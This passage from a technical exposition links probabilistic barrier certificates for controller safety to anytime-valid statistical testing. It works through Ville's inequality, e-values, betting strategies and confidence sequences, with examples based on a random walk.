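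Without noise, this keeps the system safe forever, even if a is well below 1. If h starts at 5 and a is 0.9, then h is at least 4.5 after one step and 4.05 after two, and it never becomes negative. With noise, the controller can usually enforce the inequality only on average:

E[h(x_{t+1}) | F_t] ≥ a × h(x_t).

Now h can become negative. If H is an upper bound on h, the probability that this happens within K steps is at most

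1 − (h(x_0)/H) × a^K.

Cosner and colleagues prove this by turning h upside down and rescaling it. Let

W_t = H/a^K − h(x_t)/a^t.

Up to time K, the first term is at least H/a^t, so W_t is nonnegative. It is a supermartingale because the average of h(x_{t+1})/a^(t+1) is at least h(x_t)/a^t. If h becomes negative, W_t exceeds H/a^K. Ville's inequality bounds the chance that this happens by W_0 divided by H/a^K, which equals the expression above. If h may instead fall by up to c per step on average, a similar proof gives the bound 1 − (h(x_0) − cK)/H.

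The table applies these bounds to a system with h(x_0) = 5 and H = 10. Its last column uses Freedman's inequality, discussed below.

| Steps K | a = 1 | a = 0.999 | Average fall of up to 0.001 per step | Freedman, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 54.8% | 51% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 81.6% | 60% | 34% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 99.998% | 100% | 88% |
| No end | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only a = 1 gives a useful bound with no end time, since a^K tends to zero as K grows for any smaller a. At a = 0.999, a^K halves every 693 steps. When a = 1, the function 1 − h/H is an ordinary barrier certificate, because it is nonnegative, is at least 1 wherever h is zero or negative, and does not rise on average.

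A factor below 1 permits a constant risk per step. If h stays at H with probability a at each step and otherwise drops to just below zero, its average next value is just under a × H. This process narrowly fails the condition, and its chance of surviving K steps is a^K, so no better bound can follow from the condition alone. The bound may be far too pessimistic for a particular system. The noise-free system above never escapes, but the formula gives it the same bound as this process.

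A controller must also require the average value of h over the possible next states to be high enough. Cosner and colleagues point out that if h is concave, meaning that it curves downward, its value at the average next state is higher than this average. For h(x) = 1 − x², the difference is exactly the variance of the next state, so a controller that uses h at the average next state overstates its safety.

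The 2024 paper replaces Ville's inequality with Freedman's, a bound for processes whose jumps and variance are limited. With Freedman's inequality, h no longer needs an upper limit. This matters for a walking robot that avoids an obstacle, because its distance from the obstacle can grow without limit. The last column of the table assumes that h never falls more than 1 below its expected next value and that its variance per step is at most 0.01. Over 100 steps, Freedman's bound is far lower than Ville's. But Freedman's bound increases with the total variance, which this assumption allows to grow with time, and after about 1,640 steps Ville's bound is lower. Cosner and colleagues choose finite horizons because guarantees for all time are often unattainable for noisy systems.

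### How to find a certificate

The conditions on B are inequalities that must hold at infinitely many states, so a computer cannot check them one state at a time. If the system's equations are polynomials, the computer can search for an algebraic proof instead. A polynomial is nonnegative everywhere if it is a sum of squares, as x² − 2x + 2 = (x − 1)² + 1 is. Some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares, but searching for a sum of squares is much easier than testing nonnegativity directly. The search is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem for which efficient methods exist.

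In Kushner's example of a deviation that doubles or halves, let the unsafe states be those with x² ≥ 100, and consider B(x) = x²/100. B is nonnegative because it is a square. It is at least 1 on the unsafe set because B − 1 equals 1/100 times x² − 100, the polynomial that defines the set. B minus its expected next value is zero, which is a sum of squares. In larger problems, the program solves for the coefficients of B and for multipliers like the 1/100 here, which may be polynomials. It can also minimise the bound on B over the starting states, as Prajna does.

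Polynomials of higher degree can give tighter bounds but take longer to find. In discrete time the amount of computation grows quickly, because B has to be evaluated at the next state. Steinhardt and Tedrake note that the degrees of B and of the system's equations multiply, so a quartic B and cubic equations give a polynomial of degree 12. Designing the controller at the same time as B is even harder, because the unknown controller then appears inside the unknown B. Fochesato and colleagues avoid this difficulty for linear systems by restricting B to quadratic functions and the controller to linear ones. They note that even checking whether a given candidate is a control barrier function is NP-hard in general.

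Neural networks can represent functions that low-degree polynomials cannot, and they suit systems whose controller is a neural network. Training makes a network meet the conditions at a finite sample of states but does not prove that it meets them at other states. A separate verifier checks the whole region and returns any state where a condition fails. The training program adds this state to its sample and trains again, until the verifier proves that the conditions hold throughout the region or time runs out. Some verifiers check a fine grid of points and use a limit on how fast the network's output can change to cover the states between them.

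Zhi and colleagues built a tool that first tries to prove that a system is certain to stay safe. If that fails, it bounds the probability that the system stays safe for all time, and if that probability is too low, it bounds the probability over a finite horizon. They simulate the system during training and penalise certificates whose bounds are far from the simulated results, which improved the bounds by up to 47.5 percent on their four test systems. The tool can also use a weaker, multi-step form of the certificate conditions, which reduced verification overhead by 25 percent on average.

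### Certificates for finishing a task

Many recent certificates instead concern reaching a target without first leaving the safe set. A delivery drone, for example, must reach its destination without hitting anything on the way. Cao and colleagues compare five sets of conditions for this problem with no time limit.

The oldest set combines an ordinary barrier certificate with a second function that must fall by a fixed amount on average at every step until the system reaches its target. The first function bounds the chance of ever leaving the safe set, and the second ensures that paths staying inside eventually reach the target. This demands more than the task requires, because the first bound also counts exits after the system reaches the target, such as a drone crashing a week after delivering its parcel. With normally distributed noise and a bounded safe set, the first function cannot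 give a bound below 1, even though the chance of reaching the target safely may be high.

Two other sets of constraints use a single function but assume a robust invariant set, which many systems do not have. The last two sets avoid both requirements. One uses a function that is at most 1 on the target and at most zero outside the safe set, and requires it to grow on average by a fixed factor at each step until the system reaches the target. The other uses two functions and is easier to solve by semidefinite programming because all its constraints are convex in the unknown functions, which means that any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution.

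Cao and colleagues compared the conditions on a two-dimensional test system with bounded noise, trying to prove success probabilities of 15, 50 and 65 percent. The oldest conditions failed each time, while the growth condition succeeded each time, with polynomials of degree 8, 10 and 16. A failed search does not prove that no certificate exists. On another system, the oldest conditions failed to prove 60 percent with polynomials of degree 8, then proved 85 percent with degree 10 and 90 percent with degree 12. Small neural networks failed on both systems within the limit of ten training rounds. The newer conditions apply more widely because they require nothing of the system after it arrives. The ordinary barrier certificate is still the relevant one for a system that must run indefinitely, since such a system has no endpoint.

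### What the proof takes as known

Every bound in this section depends on an average over the next state. Calculating it exactly requires knowing the system's equations, including the controller, and the probability distribution of the disturbances. But the quadratic certificates of Fochesato and colleagues use only the mean and covariance of the noise. Polynomials of higher degree require further moments, which are harder to estimate from data. The bound based on Freedman's inequality remains valid if the distribution changes, as long as the drift condition and the assumed limits on jumps and variance still hold.

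A small error in the assumed distribution can make the certified bound much too low. If the example walk rises with probability 0.45 instead of 0.4, its escape probability is 13.4 percent, nearly eight times the certified 1.7 percent. The certificate fails because 1.5^(x − 10) now grows by about 4 percent per step on average. An engineer who knew only that the probability of a rise was at most 0.45 could use (11/9)^(x − 10) instead. This function does not rise on average for any probability up to 0.45, so the resulting bound of 13.4 percent holds for all of them. The engineer would have to justify the 0.45 limit separately, because the proof assumes it.

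## Evidence that can be checked at any time

An engineer needs observations to justify a limit such as 0.45 on the walk's probability of a rise, and a running system keeps producing them. The engineer would naturally want to test the limit again every day and stop the system as soon as the data contradict it. Ordinary statistical tests can't be used this way because their guarantee covers only one planned look at the data.

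### What repeated looks do to an ordinary test

Suppose a statistician receives normally distributed measurements with variance 1 and tests whether their mean is zero. If it is, the sum of n measurements is typically about √n in size. An ordinary test at the 5 percent level rejects the null hypothesis when the sum is more than 1.96√n from zero. When the mean really is zero, such a rejection is a false alarm, and it happens 5 percent of the time at any one n. But once the sample is a hundred times larger, the early measurements account for only about a tenth of the sum's typical size, so testing again gives a nearly independent chance of a false alarm. If the statistician keeps collecting data and testing indefinitely, a false alarm is certain to occur eventually.

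In *Repeated significance tests on accumulating data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied how quickly this risk grows for binomial, normal and exponential observations. The table gives the risk for normal observations, taken from Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978).

| Looks, each at the 5% level | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
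| Chance of a false alarm | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 32% | 37% | 53% | 100% |

Many researchers check their results repeatedly while still collecting data. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference*, 56 percent of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted in an anonymous survey that they had checked for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. In Pocock's survey of 40 cancer trials, researchers had analysed the results of 33 while the trials were still in progress, and most had no rule for when to stop. The same problem arises when websites compare two versions of a page. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) examines a more careful rule, under which the experimenter stops only if the result is significant and the sample has reached the size given by a standard calculator. Even this rule gives more than twice the intended rate of false alarms after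 10,000 observations.

If the number of looks is known in advance, a stricter threshold at each look solves the problem. For ten looks, Pocock's threshold is 1.06 percent instead of 5. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit McPherson with introducing doctors to such thresholds in a two-page note. Pocock applies one to a lymphoma trial with five planned looks. At the last look, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one drug combination and in 31 of 59 on the other. This difference is significant at the 5 percent level in an ordinary test, but not at the 1.58 percent level that five looks require. A system with no end date has no planned number of looks, so no fixed threshold of this kind is strict enough.

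### From Wald's test to e-values

Abraham Wald, whose talk on collectives Ville had heard in Vienna, published a test in 1945 that does not fix the sample size in advance. It compares a null hypothesis with one alternative using a running ratio. Each observation multiplies the ratio by the observation's probability under the alternative, divided by its probability under the null. The statistician decides for the alternative if the ratio reaches an upper limit and for the null if it reaches a lower one, and otherwise takes another observation. Factories used the test for quality control during the Second World War, but few clinical trials have adopted it. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests this may be because a trial could run indefinitely if the true effect lies between the two hypotheses.

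Herbert Robbins and his collaborators developed tests without a lower limit. Such a test never accepts the null hypothesis, but it is certain to reject a false one eventually, so they called it a test of power one. In 1967 Robbins and Donald Darling defined the confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a chosen probability, all contain the true value.

These ideas attracted little attention until about 2017. By then Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk had rebuilt much of probability theory on betting games, and several groups, including Peter Grünwald's, were finding general ways to test composite null hypotheses. Ramdas and Wang (2024) note in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* that statisticians had used e-values in some form for most of a century, although the word was then only about five years old.

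### Evidence as winnings

An e-value is a nonnegative quantity, calculated from data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be read as the payoff of a £1 bet against the null. If the null is true, the bet does not make money on average, so a large payoff is evidence that the null is false.

To collect evidence over time, the statistician places one bet per observation. Before seeing the observation Y_t, she chooses a payoff S_t(y) ≥ 0 for each value y that it might take, so that under the null hypothesis

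E[S_t(Y_t) | F_{t−1}] ≤ 1.

She starts with £1 and stakes everything she has each time, so that her wealth after t observations is the product

M_t = S_1(Y_1) × S_2(Y_2) × ... × S_t(Y_t).

The history determines M_{t−1}, so the expected value of M_t given that history is M_{t−1} times the expected payoff. Under the null, this is at most M_{t−1}, so the wealth is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1, called a test supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For a false-alarm level of 5 percent, the statistician rejects the null when her wealth reaches £20. She can check her wealth after every observation and doesn't need to plan when to stop.

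*Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2020) shows that a bound on the chance of ever making an error is equivalent to a bound on the chance of an error at any stopping time. The bound also covers a time chosen in hindsight, such as the halfway point of an experiment that ended when the money ran out.

The statistician must fix each payoff before she sees the outcome. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, consider 20 tosses of a coin that give 14 heads. A gambler who had bet throughout as if the probability of heads were 0.7 would have multiplied his money by 5.18. But if he chose 0.7 after seeing that 70 percent of the tosses were heads, he did not make that bet. Choosing the best-fitting probability afterwards gives an average multiplier of about 6.3 even when the coin is fair,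 so 5.18 calculated this way is no evidence that the coin is biased.

The limit of 1 on the expected payoff must also hold exactly. *Asymptotic e-processes* (Massiani, Schulze and Mollenhauer, 2026) studies payoffs that depend on estimated quantities. If the expected payoff under the null is 1 + ε, the expected wealth after n steps is (1 + ε)^n. When ε is 0.001, the expected wealth is about 2.7 after 1,000 steps and about 22,000 after 10,000. The guarantee then holds only approximately, and only while nε stays small.

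### Testing the example walk

Suppose an observer of the example walk wants to test the null hypothesis that the probability of a rise is at most 0.4. A bet against this composite hypothesis must have an expected payoff of at most 1 for every probability from 0 to 0.4. Let the payoff be 1.5 after a rise and 2/3 after a fall. If the probability of a rise is p, the expected payoff is

1.5p + (2/3)(1 − p) = 2/3 + (5/6)p,

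which is exactly 1 at p = 0.4 and less for any smaller p. The wealth is therefore a test supermartingale for the whole composite null. Since 2/3 is 1/1.5, it equals 1.5^x_t, the process that gave the walk's escape probability earlier.

Seven more rises than falls bring the wealth to 17.1, and eight bring it to 25.6, so the observer rejects the null when the walk first reaches 8. If p is 0.4, the probability of ever rejecting is (2/3)^8, or 3.9 percent. This is below the 5 percent bound because the wealth overshoots the threshold of 20. If p is 0.3, the probability is 0.1 percent.

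Now suppose the true probability is 0.6. The logarithm of the wealth rises by log 1.5 after each rise and falls by the same amount after each fall, so on average it changes per step by

0.6 log 1.5 + 0.4 log(2/3) = 0.081,

using natural logarithms. Since log 20 is about 3.0, the wealth passes 20 after about 37 steps. The exact average is 40 steps, because the walk has to climb to 8 and gains 0.2 per step. Individual runs vary widely around this average, with a standard deviation of 31 steps.

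Being able to stop at any time makes the test somewhat less sensitive. By step 40, it has rejected the null about 65 percent of the time, while an ordinary test designed for exactly 40 steps would reject it about 79 percent of the time. With the ordinary test, however, the analyst cannot look at the results earlier or collect more data if the result is inconclusive. The betting test can continue, and with p = 0.6 it is certain to reject the null eventually.

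### Growth rate and adaptive betting

The growth rate of the wealth is the average change in its logarithm per step. It matters more than the average payoff because the payoffs multiply, so their logarithms add, and over many steps the average logarithm converges to its expected value. The table compares five bets against the same null when the true probability of a rise is 0.6. All five have an expected payoff of 1 when p is 0.4.

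| Payoff after a rise | Payoff after a fall | Average payoff | Growth rate per step | Steps to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0.9 | 1.05 | 0.042 | about 72 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.081 | about 37 |
| 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.019 | about 161 |
| 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | −0.171 | wealth shrinks |
| 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 | minus infinity | wealth lost at the first fall |

The average payoff increases down the table, but the growth rate peaks at the second bet. The last bet has the highest average because it risks all the wealth at every step. With that bet, the chance that any money is left after ten steps is 0.6 percent, and once the wealth is zero, no later evidence can restore it.

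The payoffs of the best bet are likelihood ratios, the factors in Wald's test. A rise has probability 0.6 under the alternative and 0.4 under the null, which gives 1.5, and a fall gives 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. If the true probability is q and the null probability is p, the growth rate of this bet is

D(q‖p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

known as the relative entropy of q with respect to p. For a composite null, the natural guess is that the best achievable rate is the relative entropy to the closest probability law in the null, here 0.4. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *The optimal betting wealth growth rate*, prove that this is correct under conditions that the walk meets, but that the best rate can be lower in general. The relative entropy to the closest law also limits other sequential tests. For small α, they need on average at least about log(1/α) divided by this relative entropy,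 which is the calculation that gave 37 steps.

The best bet depends on the true probability, which the statistician doesn't know. If she bets as though it were 0.6, her growth rate is the true probability's relative entropy to the null minus its relative entropy to 0.6, as Polson and colleagues show for likelihood ratios in general. Suppose the true probability is 0.45. The null is false, but her log wealth falls by about 0.04 per step on average, and she may never reject the null. If she bet as though the probability were 0.45, her log wealth would grow by 0.005 per step on average, and her wealth would pass 20 after about 580 steps.

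One solution is to learn from the data while betting. After k rises in n steps, the statistician can estimate the probability of a rise as (k + 1)/(n + 2) and base her next bet on it, or place no bet if it is 0.4 or less. Her first bet then pays 1.25 after a rise and 0.83 after a fall. The test remains valid however bad the estimates are, because each one uses only earlier steps. If she used the simple proportion k/n instead, her estimate after a first step up would be 1, so she would stake everything on another rise and lose it all if the next step were a fall.

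She can also divide her money among several bets at the start and let each part grow separately. The total is still a test supermartingale, because an average of e-values is an e-value. If she aims half the money at 0.6 and half at 0.45, the total reaches 20 once either half grows from 0.5 to 20. This takes about 45 steps instead of 37 if the true probability is 0.6, and about 720 instead of 580 if it is 0.45. The delay is modest compared with the risk of aiming everything at the wrong value.

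*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulates a school trial with no true effect and spreads the betting test's money over a continuum of effect sizes. With 100 looks at the data, an ordinary 5 percent test gave a false alarm in 37.6 percent of runs, while Ville's inequality keeps the betting test at or below 5 percent. The betting test rarely comes near its threshold when there is no effect, partly because some of the money is on effect sizes far from any that occur. Polson and colleagues make the related criticism that the threshold 1/α guarantees few false alarms but does not give the best balance between false alarms and missed effects. That balance depends on how serious each error is and how likely the alternative was to begin with.

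### When no single bet works

Some composite null hypotheses are so broad that no bet against them can make money. Suppose the null is that the walk's steps are independent and that the probability of a rise is constant but could be anything. The statistician suspects that rises and falls tend to alternate. Her payoff has to satisfy

p × S(rise) + (1 − p) × S(fall) ≤ 1

for every p. Values of p close to 1 force S(rise) to be at most 1, and values close to 0 do the same for S(fall). Her wealth can never increase, so every test supermartingale for this null is useless.

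She can instead play a separate game for each p, starting each with £1. In every game she bets on the same alternative, that the first step is equally likely to go either way and each later step reverses the previous one with probability 0.9. Her wealth in the game for p is the probability of the observed steps under this alternative, divided by their probability under p. She then reports her lowest wealth across the games, a method described in *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026). If the null is true, one of the games has the true p, and her wealth in that game has an expected value of at most 1 at every stopping time. Her lowest wealth never exceeds her wealth in that game, so its expected value is also at most 1. A nonnegative process with this property under every law in the null is an e-process, and rejecting the null when it reaches 1/α gives a false alarm with probability at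 most α.

If the steps alternate perfectly, the lowest wealth is 18.9 after six steps and 31.7 after seven, so the test rejects the null at the seventh step. Yet the lowest wealth is not a supermartingale. After a first step up, it is 0.5, and it then moves to 1.8 if the next step is down or to 0.05 if it is up. If p is 0.1, the expected next value is 1.6, more than three times the present value. The e-process condition still holds because it averages over all possible outcomes from the start, and a first step up is unlikely when p is 0.1. Every test supermartingale is an e-process, but this example shows that the converse is false. Each separate game is still a nonnegative martingale, and Ramdas and colleagues prove that every anytime-valid method that cannot be improved relies on such martingales.

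The statistician can also test this null by discarding some information and looking at the steps only in pairs. The chance that the two steps of a pair differ is 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2 for every p, so she can make a bet that multiplies her wealth by 1.8 if they differ and by 0.2 if they match. Her wealth is then a test supermartingale for someone who sees only complete pairs. On a perfectly alternating walk, it passes 20 after six pairs, or twelve steps. Ram and Ramdas prove that bets on blocks of data can match the best long-run growth rate of any e-process when the observations are independent and identically distributed under both the null and the alternative.

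### From tests to a confidence sequence

An engineer usually wants to know which values of a quantity are compatible with the data, not just whether one particular value is. A confidence sequence gives the set of compatible values by testing every value at once. In *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) construct one for observations Y_1, Y_2, ... between 0 and 1 whose mean, given the history, is the same unknown μ at every step. The observations need not be independent or follow the same distribution. For the example walk, Y_i is 1 after a rise and 0 after a fall, and μ is the probability of a rise.

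To find an upper limit on μ, the statistician plays one game for each candidate mean m, in which she bets that the observations will fall below m. Her wealth in this game is

K_n(m) = product over i = 1, ..., n of [1 + λ_i(m − Y_i)].

She chooses the size of the bet, λ_i, before seeing Y_i. It lies between 0 and 1/(1 − m), which keeps the wealth positive even when Y_i is 1. The expected payoff is 1 + λ_i(m − μ). If μ is m or higher, this is at most 1, so K_n(m) is a test supermartingale for the null hypothesis that the mean is at least m. If μ is below m, suitable bets make the wealth grow.

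At each step, the statistician rules out every m for which K_n(m) has ever reached 1/δ and keeps the rest. She makes an error only if she rules out μ, which requires K_n(μ) to reach 1/δ. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this ever happens is at most δ. Although she plays infinitely many games, she doesn't have to add up their error probabilities, because only the game for the true mean can produce an error.

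If she expects a rise probability of 0.4 and aims all her bets at it, and the walk then rises 40 times in 100 steps, her wealth is 7.5 in the game for m = 0.5, 92 for 0.55 and about 3,300 for 0.6. With δ = 5 percent, she rules out every m above about 0.522. With 400 rises in 1,000 steps, the limit drops to about 0.438, which would support the engineer's assumption that the probability is at most 0.45. If she had aimed at another value, the limit would still be valid but higher. The limit also assumes that the probability stays the same, since past steps cannot bound a probability that changes later.

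For a lower limit, she plays the opposite games, with Y_i − m in place of m − Y_i. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas divide the starting money between the two directions and obtain an interval at each step. They set the size of the bets from the data, in proportion to

√(2 log(2/δ) / (v × t × log(t + 1))),

where v is the variance estimated from earlier observations. The bets are larger when the observations vary little. They shrink over time because the candidates that remain are closer to the true mean, and a large bet against a nearby candidate loses money. A cap keeps any single bet from risking everything.

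Many earlier confidence sequences used the payoff exp(λ(Y_i − m) − λ²/8), based on Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 inequality. When m is the true mean, the expected value of this payoff is at most 1, and well below 1 if the observations vary much less than the range from 0 to 1 allows. The wealth then falls on average even in the game for the true mean, which loosens the bound, as it did for 1.2^x_t. The betting payoff 1 + λ_i(m − Y_i) has an expected value of exactly 1 in that game, regardless of the variance. In simulations by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, the betting intervals were about as wide as the older ones for fair coin tosses and much narrower for observations with low variance.

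The intervals in a confidence sequence are wider than ordinary confidence intervals at the same sample size. For normally distributed measurements with variance 1, Ramdas and colleagues give a 95 percent sequence whose interval is about 1.7 times as wide as the ordinary one after 100 measurements and twice as wide after 10,000. The ratio grows without limit, but only as the square root of the logarithm of the sample size, so the intervals still narrow to a point as data accumulate.

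## A barrier certificate read as a statistical test

The process 1.5^x_t served both as a certificate for the example walk and as the wealth in a statistical test. Every barrier certificate can be used in both ways, because dividing it by its starting value gives the wealth of someone who bets against the certificate's drift condition.

### From certificate to bet

Let B be a barrier certificate that is valid under the world model, and suppose that B(x_0) is above zero. Let τ be the first time the state is unsafe, and freeze the system there, as in the proof of the escape bound. Define

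M_t = B(x_min(t,τ)) / B(x_0).

This process starts at 1 and is never negative. The null hypothesis is that the drift condition holds along the run, so that at every step before escape

E[B(x_{t+1}) | F_t] ≤ B(x_t).

Dividing both sides by B(x_0) gives E[M_{t+1} | F_t] ≤ M_t. After escape M_t stays constant, so it is a test supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, an observer who raises an alarm when B(x_t) reaches B(x_0)/α does so falsely with probability at most α.

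Because B is at least 1 at every unsafe state, M_t is at least 1/B(x_0) when the system escapes. If an engineer has certified an escape probability of at most 1 percent, M_t is therefore at least 100 at an escape, which is evidence against the drift condition. It is also evidence against the world model, since the engineer has proved that the model implies the drift condition. If B is a neural network that no verifier has checked, B may be at fault instead. If B(x_0) is zero, the certificate rules out escape, so a single escape refutes it.

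*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* identifies the betting strategy behind this process. Someone who bets against the drift condition can multiply her wealth at each step by

1 + λ_t × (B(x_{t+1}) − B(x_t)),

where she chooses λ_t ≥ 0 before she sees the next state. Under the null, B does not rise on average, so the expected factor is at most 1. If she chooses λ_t = 1/B(x_t), the factor becomes B(x_{t+1})/B(x_t). When she multiplies these factors together, all the intermediate values cancel and leave B(x_t)/B(x_0).

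One can think of B as the price of a share that is worth at least £1 if the system escapes. A bettor who always chooses λ_t = 1/B(x_t) puts all her money into shares at the start and never sells. Her £1 buys 1/B(x_0) shares, so an escape leaves her with at least £1/B(x_0). With a smaller λ_t, she keeps some of her money in cash. With a larger one, she buys on credit, and to be sure of avoiding debt she needs to know how far the price can fall in one step.

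In the example walk, the price never falls by more than a third, so she can bet up to 3/B(x_t). The five bets compared earlier, which pay 1.15, 1.5, 1.9, 2.2 and 2.5 after a rise, are 0.3, 1, 1.8, 2.4 and 3 times 1/B(x_t). The barrier's own bet is 1/B(x_t), which pays 1.5 after a rise and had the highest growth rate of the five.

### The walk's barrier as a test

The walk's certificate is B(x) = 1.5^(x − 10), so B(0) is 1.5^(−10), or about 1.7 percent. Dividing B(x) by B(0) gives 1.5^x, which is also the likelihood ratio for an upward-step probability of 0.6 against 0.4 when the walk is at x. The safety certificate, scaled to equal 1 at the start, is therefore the same function as a statistician's best bet on 0.6.

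At a level of 5 percent, as before, the test raises its alarm at height 8, with a 3.9 percent chance of a false alarm. The barrier at that height is 0.44, so if the model is correct, 44 percent of the walks that trigger the alarm go on to reach 10, which gives the escape probability of 1.7 percent. More than half of the false alarms come from walks that turn back before they become unsafe.

If α equals B(0), the threshold is 57.7 and the test raises an alarm exactly when the walk reaches 10, so a false alarm is the same event as an escape under the model. At any smaller α, such as 1 percent, the test never raises an alarm, because the frozen walk's wealth cannot exceed 57.7. For any certificate, if α is at least B(x_0), the test raises an alarm before or at the moment of every escape.

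This makes the test depend on where the system starts. From 5, the barrier begins at 13 percent, so an escape multiplies the wealth by only 7.6, and a test at the 5 percent level can never reject. From 9, an escape multiplies it by only 1.5, which is very weak evidence because escapes from states close to the edge are common under the model.

Even after a large value, the model can remain more probable than the alternative. Suppose an engineer thought beforehand that the odds were 1,000 to 1 that the probability of a rise was 0.4 rather than 0.6. An escape from 0 divides these odds by 57.7, which leaves them at about 17 to 1 in favour of 0.4. The absence of an alarm does not confirm the model either. If the true probability of a rise is 0.45, the certificate is invalid, yet about 80 percent of walks never reach height 8.

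A test can also be read as a barrier certificate. If a test rejects when a test supermartingale M_t reaches 1/α, and we call the system "unsafe" once the test has rejected, then α × M_t starts at α, does not rise on average under the null, and is at least 1 on rejection. This makes α × M_t a barrier certificate for the event of a false alarm, provided that the state includes everything the next bet depends on. The table lists the corresponding terms in the two fields.

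| Safety certificate | Statistical test | Example walk from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Null hypothesis | A rise has probability 0.4 |
| B(x_t)/B(x_0) | Wealth M_t | 1.5^x_t |
| Drift condition | Expected payoff at most 1 | 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 1 |
| Unsafe boundary, where B reaches 1 | Rejection threshold, 1/α | Height 10, where the wealth is 57.7 |
| Escape | False alarm | The walk reaches 10 |
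| Starting value B(x_0) | Level α | 1.7% |

### Where the two uses differ

The statistician can choose her bets so that the inequality holds by construction. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to do this. She gives each possible outcome a positive weight, larger for the outcomes she wants to bet on, and divides all the weights by the highest average weight that the null permits. The resulting payoffs have an expected value of at most 1 under every law in the null. She only has to do this for the history that has occurred, one step at a time.

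For the example walk, she might choose a weight of 2 for a rise and 1/2 for a fall. If the probability of a rise is at most 0.4, the average weight is at most 1.1, and dividing by 1.1 gives payoffs of 1.82 for a rise and 0.45 for a fall. Her wealth after t steps is 2^x_t / 1.1^t. The function 2^x_t failed as a certificate because it rose on average, but dividing it by 1.1 at each step makes it a valid test.

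An engineer can't repair a certificate this way, because a barrier must be at least 1 at every unsafe state, no matter when the system arrives. If the walk reaches 10 at step t, the statistician's wealth is now 1,024 / 1.1^t. An escape at step 10 leaves her with 395, but an escape after step 72 leaves her with less than she started with. Late escapes therefore don't count as evidence, and the process gives no useful bound on the chance of ever escaping. The statistician doesn't need to become rich on every improbable path, as long as she is likely to become rich when the null is false.

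The engineer also can't choose the system's dynamics to suit the proof, except through the controller. The drift condition must hold at every safe state the system might visit, because the engineer issues the bound before the system runs. If the condition fails in a part of the safe set that most runs never reach, the bound may still be wrong. A statistician who tests the same condition sees only the states that the run visits.

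Crossing the threshold also has different consequences in testing and in safety engineering. A false alarm in a test may lead to a wasted investigation or an unnecessary shutdown, and researchers routinely accept a 5 percent chance of one. An escape may mean a collision or a blackout, which can't be reversed. When the null is false, the statistician wants her wealth to cross the threshold as soon as possible, but the engineer doesn't want the system to cross the unsafe boundary under any model. The engineer therefore has reason to set the alarm well below that boundary.

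### Every true bound has a certificate

Ville's inequality shows that a certificate implies a bound. The converse is also true. Let h(x) be the true escape probability from state x under the world model. It is nonnegative, and it equals 1 at every unsafe state. From a safe state the system must take at least one step before it can escape, so h(x) is the average of h over the possible next states:

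h(x) = E[h(x_{t+1}) | x_t = x].

The function h meets all three conditions for a barrier certificate. Any other certificate B gives an upper bound on the escape probability from every state, so B(x) ≥ h(x) for all x. The true escape probability h is therefore the smallest certificate, and the escape probability from x_0 is at most ε exactly when some certificate has B(x_0) ≤ ε. For the walk, h is 1.5^(x − 10), so no other certificate could give a tighter bound.

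The method therefore fails only when the requested bound is false, as with the bounded safe sets and unbounded noise discussed earlier. But even when a certificate exists, it can be hard to find, because calculating h means solving the original problem, and h may not be a polynomial or anything else a search program can represent. Engineers instead look for a function that lies above h, is close to it at the starting state and is simple enough to verify.

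Cao and colleagues cite a similar result for systems that must reach a target without first leaving the safe set. It uses a function v that is at most 1 on the target and at most zero outside the safe set. Until the system reaches the target or leaves the safe set, the expected next value of v must be at least its current value. Such a function with v(x_0) ≥ p exists exactly when the probability of success from x_0 is at least p, provided the system cannot stay forever in the part of the safe set outside the target. Without this assumption, a system that never moves would satisfy the conditions with v = 1 on the safe set, even if it starts outside the target and so never reaches it. A bound on the probability of escape doesn't need the assumption, because a system that stays in the safe set forever never escapes.

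The same construction gives the corresponding result in statistics. For any anytime-valid test of a single probability law, let a be the probability under that law that the test ever rejects. If the test has level α, then a is at most α. The probability that the test ever rejects, given the history so far, is a martingale under that law. It starts at a and equals 1 once the test has rejected. Divided by a, it starts at 1 and reaches 1/a, which is at least 1/α, by the time the test rejects. A statistician who bets according to this martingale and rejects when it reaches 1/α therefore rejects no later than the original test does.

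Ramdas and colleagues use such martingales to study which anytime-valid methods are admissible. A method is admissible if no other valid method is always at least as good and sometimes strictly better. Every admissible method must rely on nonnegative martingales, even if its designer never mentions them. The poor certificate 1.2^x_t gives an inadmissible test. Its expected payoff is only 0.98, so the bettor needlessly gives up 2 percent of her wealth, on average, at each step. Dividing each payoff by 0.98 gives a test that is better on every path.

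If the test rejects when the system escapes, the probability of rejection given the history is h(x_t), and the statistician's martingale is h(x_t)/h(x_0). So the smallest certificate and the test's martingale are the same process, up to the constant factor 1/h(x_0). Ramdas and colleagues also show that every nonnegative martingale that starts at 1 is a likelihood ratio between the null and some "implied alternative". Here that alternative is the world model restricted to the runs that escape.

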